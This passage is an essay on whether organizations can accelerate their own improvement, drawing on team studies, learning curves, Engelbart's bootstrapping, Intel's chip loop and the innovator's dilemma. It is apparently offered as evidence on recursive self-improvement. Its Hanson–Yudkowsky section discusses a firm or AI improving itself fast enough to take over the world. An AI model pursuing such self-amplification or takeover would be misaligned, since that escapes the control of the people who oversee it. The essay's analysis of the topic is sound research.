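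Comparing different puzzles doesn't show which feature of a task makes the difference. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) therefore varied the complexity of a single task, meaning the number of parts in the problem and the connections between them. Participants assigned students to dormitory rooms under a list of constraints and preferences. According to *Empirica*, they did this alone first and then in teams, so the researchers knew how good each person was. Teams were more efficient than even the most efficient individuals on complex versions of the task, but not on simple ones, according to the University of Pennsylvania, where one of the researchers works. In an MIT Sloan article, Almaatouq advises managers to give a complex problem to a group and a simple one to independent solvers if they want a workable answer quickly.

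That advice concerns elapsed time. A team that finishes as fast as its fastest member still uses everyone's time, so a firm that cares about cost per solution might prefer to let its people work alone.

### Large and small research teams

Laboratory puzzles last a few hours at most, but self-improvement depends on research that may take years. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) examined more than 50 million papers, patents and software products. The version published in *Nature* in 2019 covers 65 million, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019).

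They measured whether a paper displaced earlier work or built on it. The disruption score is based on all later papers that cite the paper, its sources or both. It is the share that cite only the paper, minus the share that cite both. If six of ten later papers cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only the sources, the score is 0.4. A score of 1 means that the paper completely displaced its sources, because every later paper cites it alone, and −1 means that every later paper cites both.

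Larger teams received slightly more citations but had lower disruption scores. As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but their papers were 72% more likely to be among the 5% most disruptive. Teams of ten were 50% more likely to write a highly cited paper, usually one that developed an already popular idea.

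Wu and colleagues tested whether small teams seem more disruptive because they choose different subjects. They compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, controlled for topic, and found that nearly two thirds of the effect remained. The disruption score is less reliable. If large teams cite more sources, later papers have more chances to cite one of those sources too, which lowers the score even when the idea is just as new. Small size alone also isn't enough for disruption, since small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones.

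Large teams are still useful for research. Wu and colleagues found that large teams often build their successes on earlier successful work by small teams, and some experiments need hundreds of people. But the figures are per paper and don't adjust for effort. If a ten-person paper takes ten times the work of a solo paper, a 50% higher chance of a hit is a poor return, though it may well take less than ten times the work.

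### Which tasks reward more members?

More members help most when people can do the pieces of a job separately, or when the group pools independent judgments that are better than chance. They also help with a complex puzzle whose answer one member can prove to the others, though members beyond the third may add nothing. In a vote, more members stop helping once the only errors left are ones that everybody shares. Extra members do harm when everyone must keep up with everyone else, or when one person's mistake can spoil the whole job. The research data suggest that they also make a group less likely to break with established ideas, although that evidence is weaker.

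A firm with 300 researchers can split them into a hundred teams of three and work on a hundred problems at once, though each problem then gets only as much intelligence as three people can supply. If progress consists of many small, separate gains, as Hanson expects, such a firm could improve much faster than a single team. If the next step depends on one hard insight, the other 99 teams help only by giving the firm more chances to find it.

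## How far do firms improve by learning from experience?

A firm can also improve without adding staff, because people get better at a job by repeating it and find ways to make it easier. Economists call this learning by doing, and they have probably measured it better than any other way that organizations improve themselves.

### The 80% curve

Aircraft makers noticed the pattern early. According to Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, the commander of an American air base reportedly spotted it in 1925. Theodore Wright of the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright made it public eleven years later in *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936). Each time the number of aeroplanes built doubled, the labour per plane fell by about the same percentage. The usual formula is:

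unit cost = a × x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative output, the number of units made so far, and a is the cost of the first unit. The exponent b sets how steeply the cost falls, since each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Aircraft assembly typically followed an 80% curve, so 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.322. If the first plane takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800, the fourth takes 640 and the thousandth takes about 108.

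Wright's own curve gave the average cost of all the planes built so far, as Ahern and Ritschel (2025) explain. By that measure, the first thousand planes average 108 hours each, and the thousandth takes only about 73. Thompson (2012) writes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was also careful not to call his result a learning curve. His caution was sensible, because the formula doesn't explain why costs fall.

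Suppose the factory builds 100 planes a year, and use the unit-cost version of the curve:

| Years of production | Planes built | Hours for the latest plane | Fall over the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 227 | 20% |
| 2 | 200 | 182 | 12% |
| 4 | 400 | 145 | 7% |
| 8 | 800 | 116 | 4% |
| 16 | 1,600 | 93 | 2% |
| 32 | 3,200 | 74 | 1% |

If the factory builds planes at a constant rate, each 20% cut in cost takes twice as long as the one before. Costs fall at a steady rate only if cumulative output grows exponentially. If it grows by 10% a year, costs fall by about 3% a year. To cut costs by 20% every year, the factory would have to double its cumulative output every year, which would mean building 25,600 planes in its tenth year.

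Learning curves vary with the type of work. Hirschmann reported that an 80% curve is common when hand assembly makes up three quarters of the work and machining the rest. When the proportions are reversed, the curve is around 90%, and the thousandth unit still takes about 350 hours. He reasoned that people do the learning, so an operation with fewer people has less capacity to learn.

Organizations also vary widely in how much they learn from experience. Argote and Epple reported in *Learning curves in manufacturing* (1990) that some make remarkable productivity gains while others learn little or nothing. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) estimated that gains from experience range from a few percent to tenfold.

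### How much of the gain is learning?

Costs can fall as output accumulates even if nobody learns anything. The best-known example is the Liberty ship, a cargo ship that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. The labour needed for each ship fell steeply, and economists long cited the yards as a model of learning by doing. In 2001 the economist Peter Thompson found from the records that the yards had kept investing in new equipment as they built. Earlier studies had left out this investment, which accounted for a large part of the gain they credited to learning.

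Falling costs can also raise cumulative output, because a firm whose costs fall for any reason can cut its price and sell more. Wartime production helps separate this effect from learning, since governments ordered weapons to fight a war, not because they had become cheap. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied American production in the Second World War and attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience, and the other half to a trend over time that didn't depend on how much a factory had made.

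For the argument from organizations, buying better equipment still counts as self-improvement. But other firms usually make the equipment, and a trend that continues regardless of a factory's output may also come from outside the factory. The curve due to a firm's own experience may therefore be much flatter than the 80% curve.

### A year in a car plant

Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied a cleaner case, following nearly 200,000 cars through one assembly plant over a year in which its equipment hardly changed. The plant had just switched to a redesigned car and to working in teams, so there was a lot to learn. Defects fell from about 70 per car to about 20 in the first eight weeks, and to about 10 by the end of the year.

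Each doubling of cumulative output cut defects by about 19%, close to the 20% cut of an 80% learning curve. Defects fell quickly in the first eight weeks because cumulative output grew a hundredfold. Inspectors who checked 15 to 20 finished cars a day also found that quality had improved by about 70%, which suggests that workers hadn't just stopped reporting problems.

The plant added a second shift seven weeks after the first. Its workers were new and had spent only a week watching the first shift, yet from the start they made fewer mistakes than the first shift did. The same workstations tended to cause trouble on both shifts, although different people worked at them. Holding absences to the level of the plant's better weeks would have reduced defects by only about 1%.

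So the plant must have stored most of its knowledge outside its workers' heads. Each team had a whiteboard where workers wrote down problems, and about every two weeks managers came to deal with those they could fix cheaply. Once a manager has changed a tool or a procedure, the next person to do the job benefits even without knowing about the problem. Levitt and colleagues say in the version published in 2013 that workers were an important channel for learning but did not retain most of the knowledge.

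Transfer was less complete at another plant that added a second shift, where *Organizational Learning Curves* (Epple, Argote and Devadas, 1991) found that much of the knowledge carried over, but not all of it.

### Forgetting

Lockheed built 250 of its L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. For *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard obtained the labour hours for each one. The hours per plane followed an ordinary learning curve at first. Plane 112, in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose, peaking at plane 181 in 1980.

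Benkard argues that hours per plane rose because Lockheed lost experience when it laid people off. Yearly output varied between 4 and 42 planes, and when orders returned, the company often couldn't rehire the workers it had let go. A strike in late 1977 doesn't explain the rise well, because production was already slow at the time and hours per plane peaked more than two years later. The rise also doesn't fit the idea that Lockheed kept paying idle workers during a slump, since hours per plane would then have been highest when output was lowest, but they peaked when output had recovered.

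A union contract made the losses worse. Senior workers could claim better jobs that became vacant, and the company then had to fill the jobs they left, so one opening could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. In a layoff, senior workers could also take junior workers' jobs. Lockheed also introduced a shorter version of the plane in 1978, and Benkard found that experience with the older models carried over only partly to new ones.

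Staff turnover seems to have mattered much more at Lockheed than absences did at the car plant, probably because the two firms kept their knowledge in different places. Airliner assembly was mostly manual work, and workers might spend four weeks on a single assembly. Benkard thought that learning in such industries comes mainly from workers' own practice, and in capital-intensive industries mainly from engineers and managers adjusting the process. A factory can keep using an adjusted machine after its operator leaves.

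It is hard to say how fast organizations forget. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, concluded that organizations quickly lose knowledge gained through production. Part of their evidence came from wartime shipbuilding, but Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used archive data and estimated much slower forgetting at the Liberty yards. Levitt and colleagues estimated that the plant they studied lost 3–7% of its accumulated experience every week, but allowing for forgetting hardly improved the fit of their equation.

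Learning and forgetting are especially hard to separate when production is steady. Benkard notes that the same data might fit a 20% fall in cost per doubling with no forgetting, or a 25% fall with 5% forgetting. Lockheed's record is so informative because its output swung widely.

### Do learning curves flatten out?

Forgetting can produce a plateau. Suppose a plant makes the same number of cars every week and loses 3.5% of its accumulated experience each week. Its experience stops growing at about 28 weeks' worth of output, because the plant then loses as much each week as it gains. With a 7% loss, the limit is about 13 weeks' worth. Defects then stop falling unless the plant produces faster, and even doubling weekly output would reduce them only as much as one doubling of experience does.

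Hirschmann thought many plateaus were illusions. At one oil refinery, maintenance labour fell from 1949 and seemed to be levelling off by 1956, but by 1958 it had dropped back to its original trend. He worried that managers who believe further improvement is impossible will stop encouraging it, which would make the plateau real. He also described rises in labour at the end of a contract, when a firm moves workers to other jobs, and after interruptions or changes of model.

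One later data point is weak evidence, and Hirschmann was trying to persuade managers to use the curve. But some improvements have continued for many years. He reported that the investment cost of one refining process fell for 33 years. Levitt and colleagues mention a Swedish ironworks at Horndal, where output per worker-hour rose by about 2% a year for 15 years without new investment. A plant with steady output on an 80% curve would improve at that rate in its sixteenth year.

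But there are also reasons to expect limits. In the model that Jovanovic and Nyarko use, skill is knowledge, and someone who repeats an activity learns to make better decisions about it. If the activity never changes, the improvement is limited, because no decision can be better than the best one. For example, if a job takes at least 100 hours and poor oven settings add 900/n hours to the nth unit, the first unit takes 1,000 hours, the tenth takes 190, the hundredth takes 109 and the thousandth takes 101. The last figure is close to the 108 hours on the 80% curve, but here more practice can save only about one more hour per unit. A factory depends on thousands of such decisions, and if people start improving some of them much later than others, total cost may keep falling for years.

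It can take years to tell a plateau from a slow learning curve. Before its redesign, the car plant had made the previous models for over six years, and in the last year defects had changed only slightly. That could be a plateau, but it could also fit an 80% curve, which at constant output predicts a fall of only about 5% in the seventh year. Neither pattern resembles an accelerating process.

### Better at the task, but no better at learning

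To quantify this with the growth law from the first section, let ability, I, be the number of units a firm can make per hour of labour, and suppose the number of workers is fixed. As the workers learn, they make more units in a year and so gain experience faster, which creates a feedback loop. For an 80% curve, r = 2 − 1/b, or about −1.1. Because r is below zero, each year's gain in productivity is smaller than the last, even in absolute terms. Productivity doubles only when the firm has been producing for slightly more than four times as long. For r to exceed 1, b would have to exceed 1, which means each doubling of total output would have to cut the cost of a unit by more than half.

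The exponent b is the part of the formula closest to an ability to learn, and experience doesn't change it. A firm that got better at learning should have a higher b on its next product than on its last. The car plant offers a rough test, because it introduced two variants of its new car later in the year. Each doubling of output cut defects by about 20% on the original car, but by only 12% and 14% on the variants.

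This isn't a fair test of the plant's ability to learn, since the variants shared much of their design with the original car and the plant may already have solved the easiest problems. But both variants began with many more defects than the original had by then. The last variant to launch still had about 16 defects per car over the final 12 weeks, twice as many as either of the other two models, and its launch temporarily raised defects on the original car by almost 30%.

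A defect on one car also raised the number of defects on at least the next 15 cars, perhaps because a worker who stopped to fix it had less time for the cars that followed. The plant was making far fewer mistakes by the end of the year, but this effect was as strong as it had been at the beginning.

Some firms try to raise b itself, for example by teaching their staff methods of improvement. Ordinary experience doesn't raise b, and it can make a better but unfamiliar method look worse than the one they have practised.

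However, the diminishing returns depend on the number of workers staying fixed. Suppose instead that every unit sold pays for the same small permanent addition to the staff. The workforce is then proportional to cumulative output, and r is 2 for any learning curve that slopes downward, so the firm would explode even on a 90% curve. But customers would have to keep buying ever more planes at the same price, and recruits would have to work as well as experienced staff from their first day.

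## Has any organization improved its own power to improve?

The factories in the previous section got better at building cars and planes without getting better at learning. Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse, spent most of his career working on how organizations could get better at learning. His *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (2002) divides an organization's work into three levels. "A" activities are its ordinary business, such as making cars. "B" activities improve how it does that business, for instance through research or new software. "C" activities improve how it improves, perhaps by finding better ways for research teams to share what they learn.

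Engelbart expected the returns on B activities to eventually fall as a firm spent more on them. He thought spending on C would make B more productive, which would make A more productive, and called this "a kind of compound return".

Three levels don't produce compound growth by themselves, though. Suppose a workshop makes 100 chairs a year, and an improvement team raises its yearly output by 10 chairs every year. Output reaches 200 after ten years and 300 after twenty. If a second team helps the first one improve, so that the yearly gain starts at 10 chairs and grows by 2 each year, output reaches 290 after ten years and 680 after twenty. But by then growth has slowed to less than 8% a year. In the long run output rises with the square of time, as the growth law predicts for r = 0.5. A fourth level would raise r to two thirds, but no number of extra levels would bring it to 1 unless the improvements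 also feed back into the top level.

Engelbart's plan included such a loop, in which the people who worked on improvement would be the first to use whatever they invented. He called it bootstrapping, after the image of someone lifting himself by his own bootstraps. His example was a computer starting up, when a small program loads a larger one that can load still more.

### Engelbart's laboratory

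Engelbart tried this at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in the 1960s. His team built a working system for writing, linking and sharing documents on a screen. In 1968 he demonstrated it in San Francisco to about a thousand computer professionals, who saw a mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing decades before most people used them. The team relied on its own inventions, and Engelbart recalled that hyperlinks were "quite literally a critical part" of how its members kept track of their work.

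Engelbart also thought C activities, which aim to find out how improvement works, needed different management. He wanted several groups to try different routes to the same goal and share what they learned along the way, whereas a firm that wants new accounting software chooses one product and installs it.

Hanson's *Friendly Teams* (2008) says Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his laboratory's team dispersed. Jacobson's *A Comprehensive Strategy For Bootstrapping Organizations Into the 21st Century*, a 1991 seminar notice, says he then worked for a computer-services company and the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas before founding an institute to pursue bootstrapping. Asked in 2010 how many of his ideas the world had put into practice, he half-jokingly answered "3.6%", according to Knowledge Federation's *The Incredible History of Doug Engelbart*.

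Engelbart blamed the market, arguing that customers can't judge the value of something they have never used and that designers prefer products a beginner can pick up at once. A tricycle is easier to ride than a bicycle, but a bicycle is better for a long journey. This may explain why so few outsiders adopted his methods, but not why his own team failed to pull far ahead of everyone else after years with the tools and training.

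### A firm that could take over the world

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects the posts from their 2008 debate, opens with a thought experiment by Hanson. People use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes they then use the improved tools to improve the first ones. A better lathe cuts more accurate screws, which go into a still better lathe. Hanson wrote that bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that only three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

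He then imagined a company called UberTool, which believes it has found a set of tools exceptionally good at improving one another. It plans to spend millions of dollars pushing them through such a burst, selling a few minor patents but keeping its main improvements secret, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries and basically "take over the world". Hanson asked his readers what would convince them, as venture capitalists, that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

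Hanson thought Engelbart had come closer to UberTool's plan than anyone else he knew of, although Engelbart never suggested that his team would take over the world. Engelbart saw early on that computer tools could improve each other, knew in detail what many of them would look like, and led a skilled team for years. Yet *Friendly Teams* concludes that the tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, "even at the task of improving their tools". Hanson based this judgement on the team's history and offered no measurements of its productivity. He doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. He asked why the same plan should sound reasonable for a small team of AIs if it sounds unreasonable for UberTool.

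Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak because the minds in it stayed the same. Cutting and pasting text is much easier on a computer than on a typewriter, but the hard part of research is having ideas, and Engelbart's tools didn't change the brain processes that produce them. Suppose researchers spend 10% of their time writing and filing and the rest thinking. Tools that cut the writing and filing time to zero would speed up their work by 11%, and no later tool of the same kind could add anything. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) compares the loop to buying bonds whose interest is too low to buy many more bonds.

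Even a large gain inside the laboratory would have made little difference if most of its technology came from elsewhere. In Yudkowsky's example, a firm creates 1% of the progress it uses, so becoming 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. This is close to Hanson's point about the large community, and the two largely agree about why a real UberTool would fail, but they disagree about whether AI would be different. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could improve its own thinking and eventually do the outside community's work itself. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would build on their earlier successes any more than human teams with tools do.

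### Intel and its own chips

Intel, Naam's favourite example, uses faster chips to design even faster ones. In the 2010 passage that Vinding quotes, Naam explained that faster chips let Intel run more sophisticated simulations, while its design software takes over more of the work from the hundreds of people on each chip.

*Sustained Strong Recursion* proposes testing the strength of this loop by changing the engineers' computers and seeing how much the rate of progress changes. At the time, chip density was supposed to double every eighteen months. Yudkowsky guessed that the next doubling would take about nineteen months if Intel's engineers had only 1998 computers, and about seventeen if they had computers from 2018 but didn't know how to make them. On that guess, a roughly hundredfold increase in computing power speeds up research by only 6%.

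A reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a machine from 1998. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many old machines for a small fraction of its income, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new manufacturing methods might be a real problem. He added that he had never worked at Intel and would accept correction from someone who had. In any case, his test misses part of the loop, because Intel's chips also help the outside companies that write its design software and build its manufacturing equipment.

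He contrasted this with an imaginary Intel whose engineers are software running on its chips. As he put it, "Intel's engineers running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers." Each doubling in speed would halve the time needed for the next, from eighteen months to nine to four and a half and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. He didn't think this would happen, and Hanson complained that the model leaves out ingredients found in even the simplest models of growth. One is anything that doesn't speed up with the engineers. If the first eighteen months include 1.8 months of waiting for a factory to make test chips, and the factory never gets faster, no doubling can take less than 1.8 months. Chip speed would still grow only exponentially, at a rate approaching ten times the old one.

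William Hertling's 2014 reply to Naam describes a scenario in which cheaper hardware turns one AI into a whole civilization. The number of computers needed to run the first AI could run about a hundred such AIs after ten years and 10,000 after twenty. Hertling doesn't discuss Intel, but the company's loop lacked this kind of growth, since better chips never gave it thousands of extra engineers. However, Hertling took the progress in hardware as given, so his population of AIs could grow without improving itself, as long as the chip industry kept improving.

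### The invention of the research laboratory

Changing how people do research is a C activity in Engelbart's sense, and some organizations have done it. Thomas Edison opened a laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, in 1876, where machinists, glassblowers and chemists worked full-time on inventions. He reportedly promised a minor invention every ten days and a big one every six months or so. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead later called "the invention of the method of invention" the greatest invention of the nineteenth century.

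It was a large improvement, but Edison couldn't keep repeating it. In 1887 he moved to a much bigger laboratory at West Orange, where he needed about ten years to develop a new storage battery. Meanwhile other companies set up their own laboratories.

The most famous of these was Bell Labs, which the telephone company AT&T established in 1925. Its researchers invented the transistor in 1947 and the Unix operating system in 1969. Transistors made computers cheaper and more reliable, which helped Bell Labs because it used computers in its research, but other organizations gained much more. AT&T started licensing the transistor to other firms in 1952. William Shockley, one of the inventors, left to start a company in California. Eight of his employees then left to found Fairchild Semiconductor, and two of them later founded Intel.

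Engelbart would have expected this. He thought that even competitors could share C activities, and gave the example of rival manufacturers who developed common quality standards. If better ways of doing research spread so easily, we should look for their effects in a whole industry as well as in the firm that discovers them.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that the number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but that keeping up this pace now took more than eighteen times as many researchers. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so the estimate also counts spending on computers and other equipment. The researchers at the end of the period had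 vastly better computers than those at the beginning. The figures therefore already include any help from the Intel loop, and that help wasn't nearly enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

Spread over about 21 doublings, an eighteenfold increase means that each doubling took about 15% more researchers than the one before. In Jones's model from the first section, this makes β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, about 0.2 if researchers never duplicate each other's work. The value of r then depends on how fast the research staff grows:

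| Research staff each time chip density doubles | r |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.8 |
| Grows by 15%, as it did | 1 |
| Doubles | 1.8 |

Falling research productivity therefore rules out an explosion in chip density if the number of researchers is fixed, but not if that number doubles whenever density does. Allowing for a lot of duplicated research (λ = 0.6) lowers the last figure only to about 1.5.

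These values are based on chip density as the measure of ability, and another measure can reverse the result. Bloom and his colleagues estimate that β is about 3 for the American economy as a whole, with ability measured by productivity. Then r would be about −1 even if the number of researchers doubled every time productivity did. An explosion is therefore much more plausible to someone who expects AI research to behave like chip design than to someone who expects it to behave like the economy.

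A fall in research productivity also does not show what caused it. In a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky, Naam pointed to "Eroom's law" in drug development (Dvorsky and Naam, in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity*). The law, whose name is "Moore" spelled backwards, describes how the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. Biology may have become harder, but regulators also asked for more evidence, and each new drug had to improve on a growing stock of cheap old ones. Badly run laboratories could have produced a similar decline.

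Still, the evidence suggests that these organizations' improvements did help them improve further, but with returns too weak for an explosion. Engelbart's team used its own tools, and Intel designs chips on computers that contain its chips. The chip industry had a stronger loop than either, because it sold better chips and spent part of the income on more researchers. Even that only kept density growing at a steady rate. No human organization could have stayed in the last row of the table for long. If research staff had doubled every time density doubled, it would have grown about two million times larger by 2014. An industry that began with 4,000 researchers would have needed more than eight billion, more people than were alive.

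## Why do successful organizations stop improving?

The chip industry kept up its pace of improvement for decades by spending more and more on research. But many firms fall behind while they still have plenty of money and good engineers, partly because they have become so good at what they already do.

### Competency traps

Suppose a firm's usual method earns 10 per use. A new method earns only 6 at first, because nobody has practised it, but earns 1 more with each use until it reaches 15.

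| Use | New method earns | Total gain or loss from switching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −4 |
| 3 | 8 | −9 |
| 5 | 10 | −10 |
| 7 | 12 | −7 |
| 9 | 14 | 0 |
| 10 | 15 | +5 |

The firm recovers its losses by the ninth use, and from the tenth it earns 5 more every time. But if it tries each method once and keeps whichever pays more that day, it will never switch.

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, called this a competency trap. More practice with the old method makes the trap worse. If the old method had improved to 12, the loss from switching would reach 21, and the firm would not recover it until the fifteenth use of the new method. They thought firms were more likely to escape if the new method was far better or quick to learn. If the new method improved by 3 with each use, for instance, the firm would be ahead by the fourth use.

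A manager who knew all these figures would switch, but nobody knows in advance that the new method will reach 15, and plenty of methods that start at 6 stay there. Success also makes it harder to tell which methods work. Levitt and March pointed out that in very good times only an exceptionally bad routine leads to failure, so people credit their success to whatever they happened to be doing.

### Learning too fast from each other

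March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, used "exploitation" for refining what an organization already knows how to do and "exploration" for trying new things. Exploitation pays off sooner and more reliably, so organizations that learn from results tend to do more and more of it. March also built a simulation in which an organization can stop learning too early even though its members gladly learn from it. It works like this:

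1. Reality consists of 30 facts, each set at random to 1 or −1.
2. The organization has 50 members. On each fact, a member starts with a random belief of 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means no opinion. The organization also has a "code" of official beliefs, which starts at 0 on everything.
3. In each round, a member who disagrees with an official belief adopts it with probability p₁. Members keep their own beliefs on facts about which the code has no opinion.
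4. The code learns from the members who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with it on some fact, it may adopt their view. The probability is 1 − (1 − p₂)^k, where k is the number of them who disagree minus the number who agree. With p₂ = 0.5 and k = 3, this is 87.5%.
5. The rounds continue until the members and the code agree about everything.

March ran each version of his simulation 80 times. Learning stopped once everyone shared the same beliefs, including some false ones. Organizations finished with more true beliefs when their members were slow to adopt the organization's code, its set of official beliefs. The best results came when members learned slowly from the code and the code learned quickly from them.

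The reason is that the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. If a new employee is right about something the organization has wrong, fast training may change the employee's mind before anyone else picks up the idea. Organizations that mixed fast and slow learners also ended up knowing more than those where everyone learned at one speed, even when the average speed was the same. But the fast learners got most of the benefit from knowledge that came mostly from the slow ones, so no individual had a reason to learn slowly.

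Staff turnover can help for the same reason. March's recruits knew less than the people they replaced, but they were more likely to disagree with the code. This was especially useful when reality kept changing. When each fact had a 2% chance of flipping each round and there was no turnover, the code's knowledge rose at first and then fell to no better than chance. Giving each member a 10% chance of leaving each round prevented this. Lockheed's layoffs had the opposite effect, because the workers took their skills with them.

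This is a simulation, so it shows only that the mechanism could work. It makes organizations look better at learning than they are, because the code always learns from the people who know most, whereas a real firm may promote people who agree with the boss. But nobody in the simulation can test a belief against reality, which makes it too pessimistic. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds more features of real organizations to March's model, found that experimentation helped a great deal if it was not excessive.

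March also argued that learning can make exceptional results rarer by making work more consistent. Suppose the scores of a firm's projects follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and a score of 130 counts as a breakthrough. About one project in 740 will reach it. If better training raises the mean to 105 but cuts the standard deviation to 7, only about one in 5,600 will. The firm is better off if progress consists of many small gains, but worse off if progress depends on breakthroughs.

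### The innovator's dilemma

Christensen argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that good management can itself cause a firm to fail. He studied disk drives because new generations replaced old ones quickly. The drives shrank from 14 inches across in mainframes to 8 inches in minicomputers, 5.25 inches in early desktop computers, and then 3.5 and 2.5 inches.

In Christensen's account, smaller disk drives at first stored too little for the established firms' best customers. New firms sold them to makers of smaller computers, who cared more about size or price. The established firms could have built the smaller drives too, but they spent their money on improvements their best customers asked for. Eventually the established firms' drives stored more than many of those customers needed, while the smaller drives had become good enough, and the new firms took over the older market as well.

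Established disk drive makers were late to adopt new generations of drives. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) used trade reports covering the whole industry and found that only about half of the major firms in one generation ever made drives of the next. Those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark had already proposed another explanation in 1990. They distinguished improving a product's parts from changing how the parts fit together, which they called architectural innovation. A maker of ceiling fans can easily adopt a better motor. A portable fan also has a motor and blades, but its size, noise and airflow depend on each other in new ways. The company's departments usually match the parts of its existing product, and their staff have learned what to tell each other and what to ignore. Those habits mislead them when the parts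 fit together differently.

Their evidence came from aligners, the machines that position a circuit pattern over a silicon wafer. Engineers at Kasper, a leading maker, examined a new aligner from Canon and dismissed it as a copy of their own, missing the changes that made it better. *The Other Disruption* (2017) notes that Henderson found four such waves of change in the industry and that prices stayed stable through them. Therefore, cheap products for undemanding customers can't explain what happened to the aligner firms.

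### Competing with your own product

An established firm may also have a sensible reason to wait. Suppose a new drive would earn 100 but reduce the firm's profits on its old drive by 60, a loss economists call cannibalization. The firm would gain only 40, while a newcomer with no old drive would gain the full 100.

Igami estimated how much cannibalization, the loss of a firm's old sales to its own new product, affected the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. In his model, each established firm decides every year whether to switch, wait or leave the industry, taking its rivals into account. In the 2013 version, he fitted the model to the industry's history, then split each established firm into two independent businesses so that the one considering the new drive had no old sales to protect. With this change, the established firms in the model switched much sooner.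 The published version (Igami 2017) attributes at least 57% of the gap between established firms and newcomers to cannibalization. Established firms also wanted to enter the new market before their rivals, and would have waited even longer without that incentive.

The model also implies that established firms paid less to adopt the new drive than newcomers did. This doesn't rule out organizational inertia, because the newcomers' costs include the cost of entering the industry, and Igami acknowledges that newcomers may have been better at the innovation itself. Some of the delay could therefore still come from the problems Henderson and Clark described.

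Cannibalization makes a firm less willing to improve, but not less able. The effect tends to grow with success, because a firm with more sales has more to lose. But someone else can still make the improvement. The average capacity of disk drives kept rising at a roughly constant rate while firms came and went, so a leading firm's failure to improve is weak evidence that improvement had become hard.

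### What survives the criticism

The historian Jill Lepore attacked Christensen's theory in her *New Yorker* article *The Disruption Machine* (Lepore, 2014). Slate (2014) considered her rereading of Christensen's cases the strongest part of the article. Christensen presented the disk-drive maker Seagate as a typical victim of the innovator's dilemma, but it remained one of the industry's leading firms. In 1996 it bought Conner Peripherals, a newcomer that had beaten it to the 3.5-inch market.

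Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked far more cases. For MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), they asked experts about 77 examples from two of Christensen's books, one of them written with Michael Raynor. They looked for four elements of the theory:

| Element | Cases without it, according to the experts |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their product | 24 |
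| The product came to exceed customers' needs | 60 |
| Established firms were able to respond | 30 |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 29 |

Only seven cases had all four elements. If the elements occurred independently at these rates, we would expect four or five such cases by chance, so there is little sign that they tend to occur together. The experts may have misjudged some cases, but the sample should have favoured the theory because its proponents picked the examples.

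The theory has also made bad predictions. Christensen and Joseph Bower warned that firms which ignored 1.8-inch drives would lose to new competitors. When a marketing executive at Conner publicly disagreed, they told him he was making the mistake they had warned against. Manufacturers later stopped making 1.8-inch drives, while 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the market.

Established firms are often late to adopt a new generation of technology, even when they could build it, and some never recover. Igami's data support this better than Christensen's examples, because the data cover a whole industry and include the firms that adapted. It is wrong, though, to claim that newcomers nearly always displace established firms or that products usually become better than customers need.

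### Do firms age?

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009 and found that the death rate hardly depended on a company's age, except that deaths were rarer in the first few years. About half of the companies disappeared within ten years, though estimates of the time this took ranged from seven years to twelve. The death rate should rise with age if companies accumulate bad habits and fall if they keep getting better at surviving, but after the first few years the study found neither pattern.

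British companies followed a similar pattern. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* reports that 19 of 1,513 companies survived from 1948 to 2018. With a half-life of ten years, about twelve would have survived.

However, most of these "deaths" were not failures. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of those in North America, while bankruptcy accounted for 4.5% and liquidation 3.5%. A firm may disappear from the records because a larger one bought it for its products and staff. Daepp and colleagues also counted age from a company's first sales report in their database, which may come long after its founding. They therefore missed firms that died before going public.

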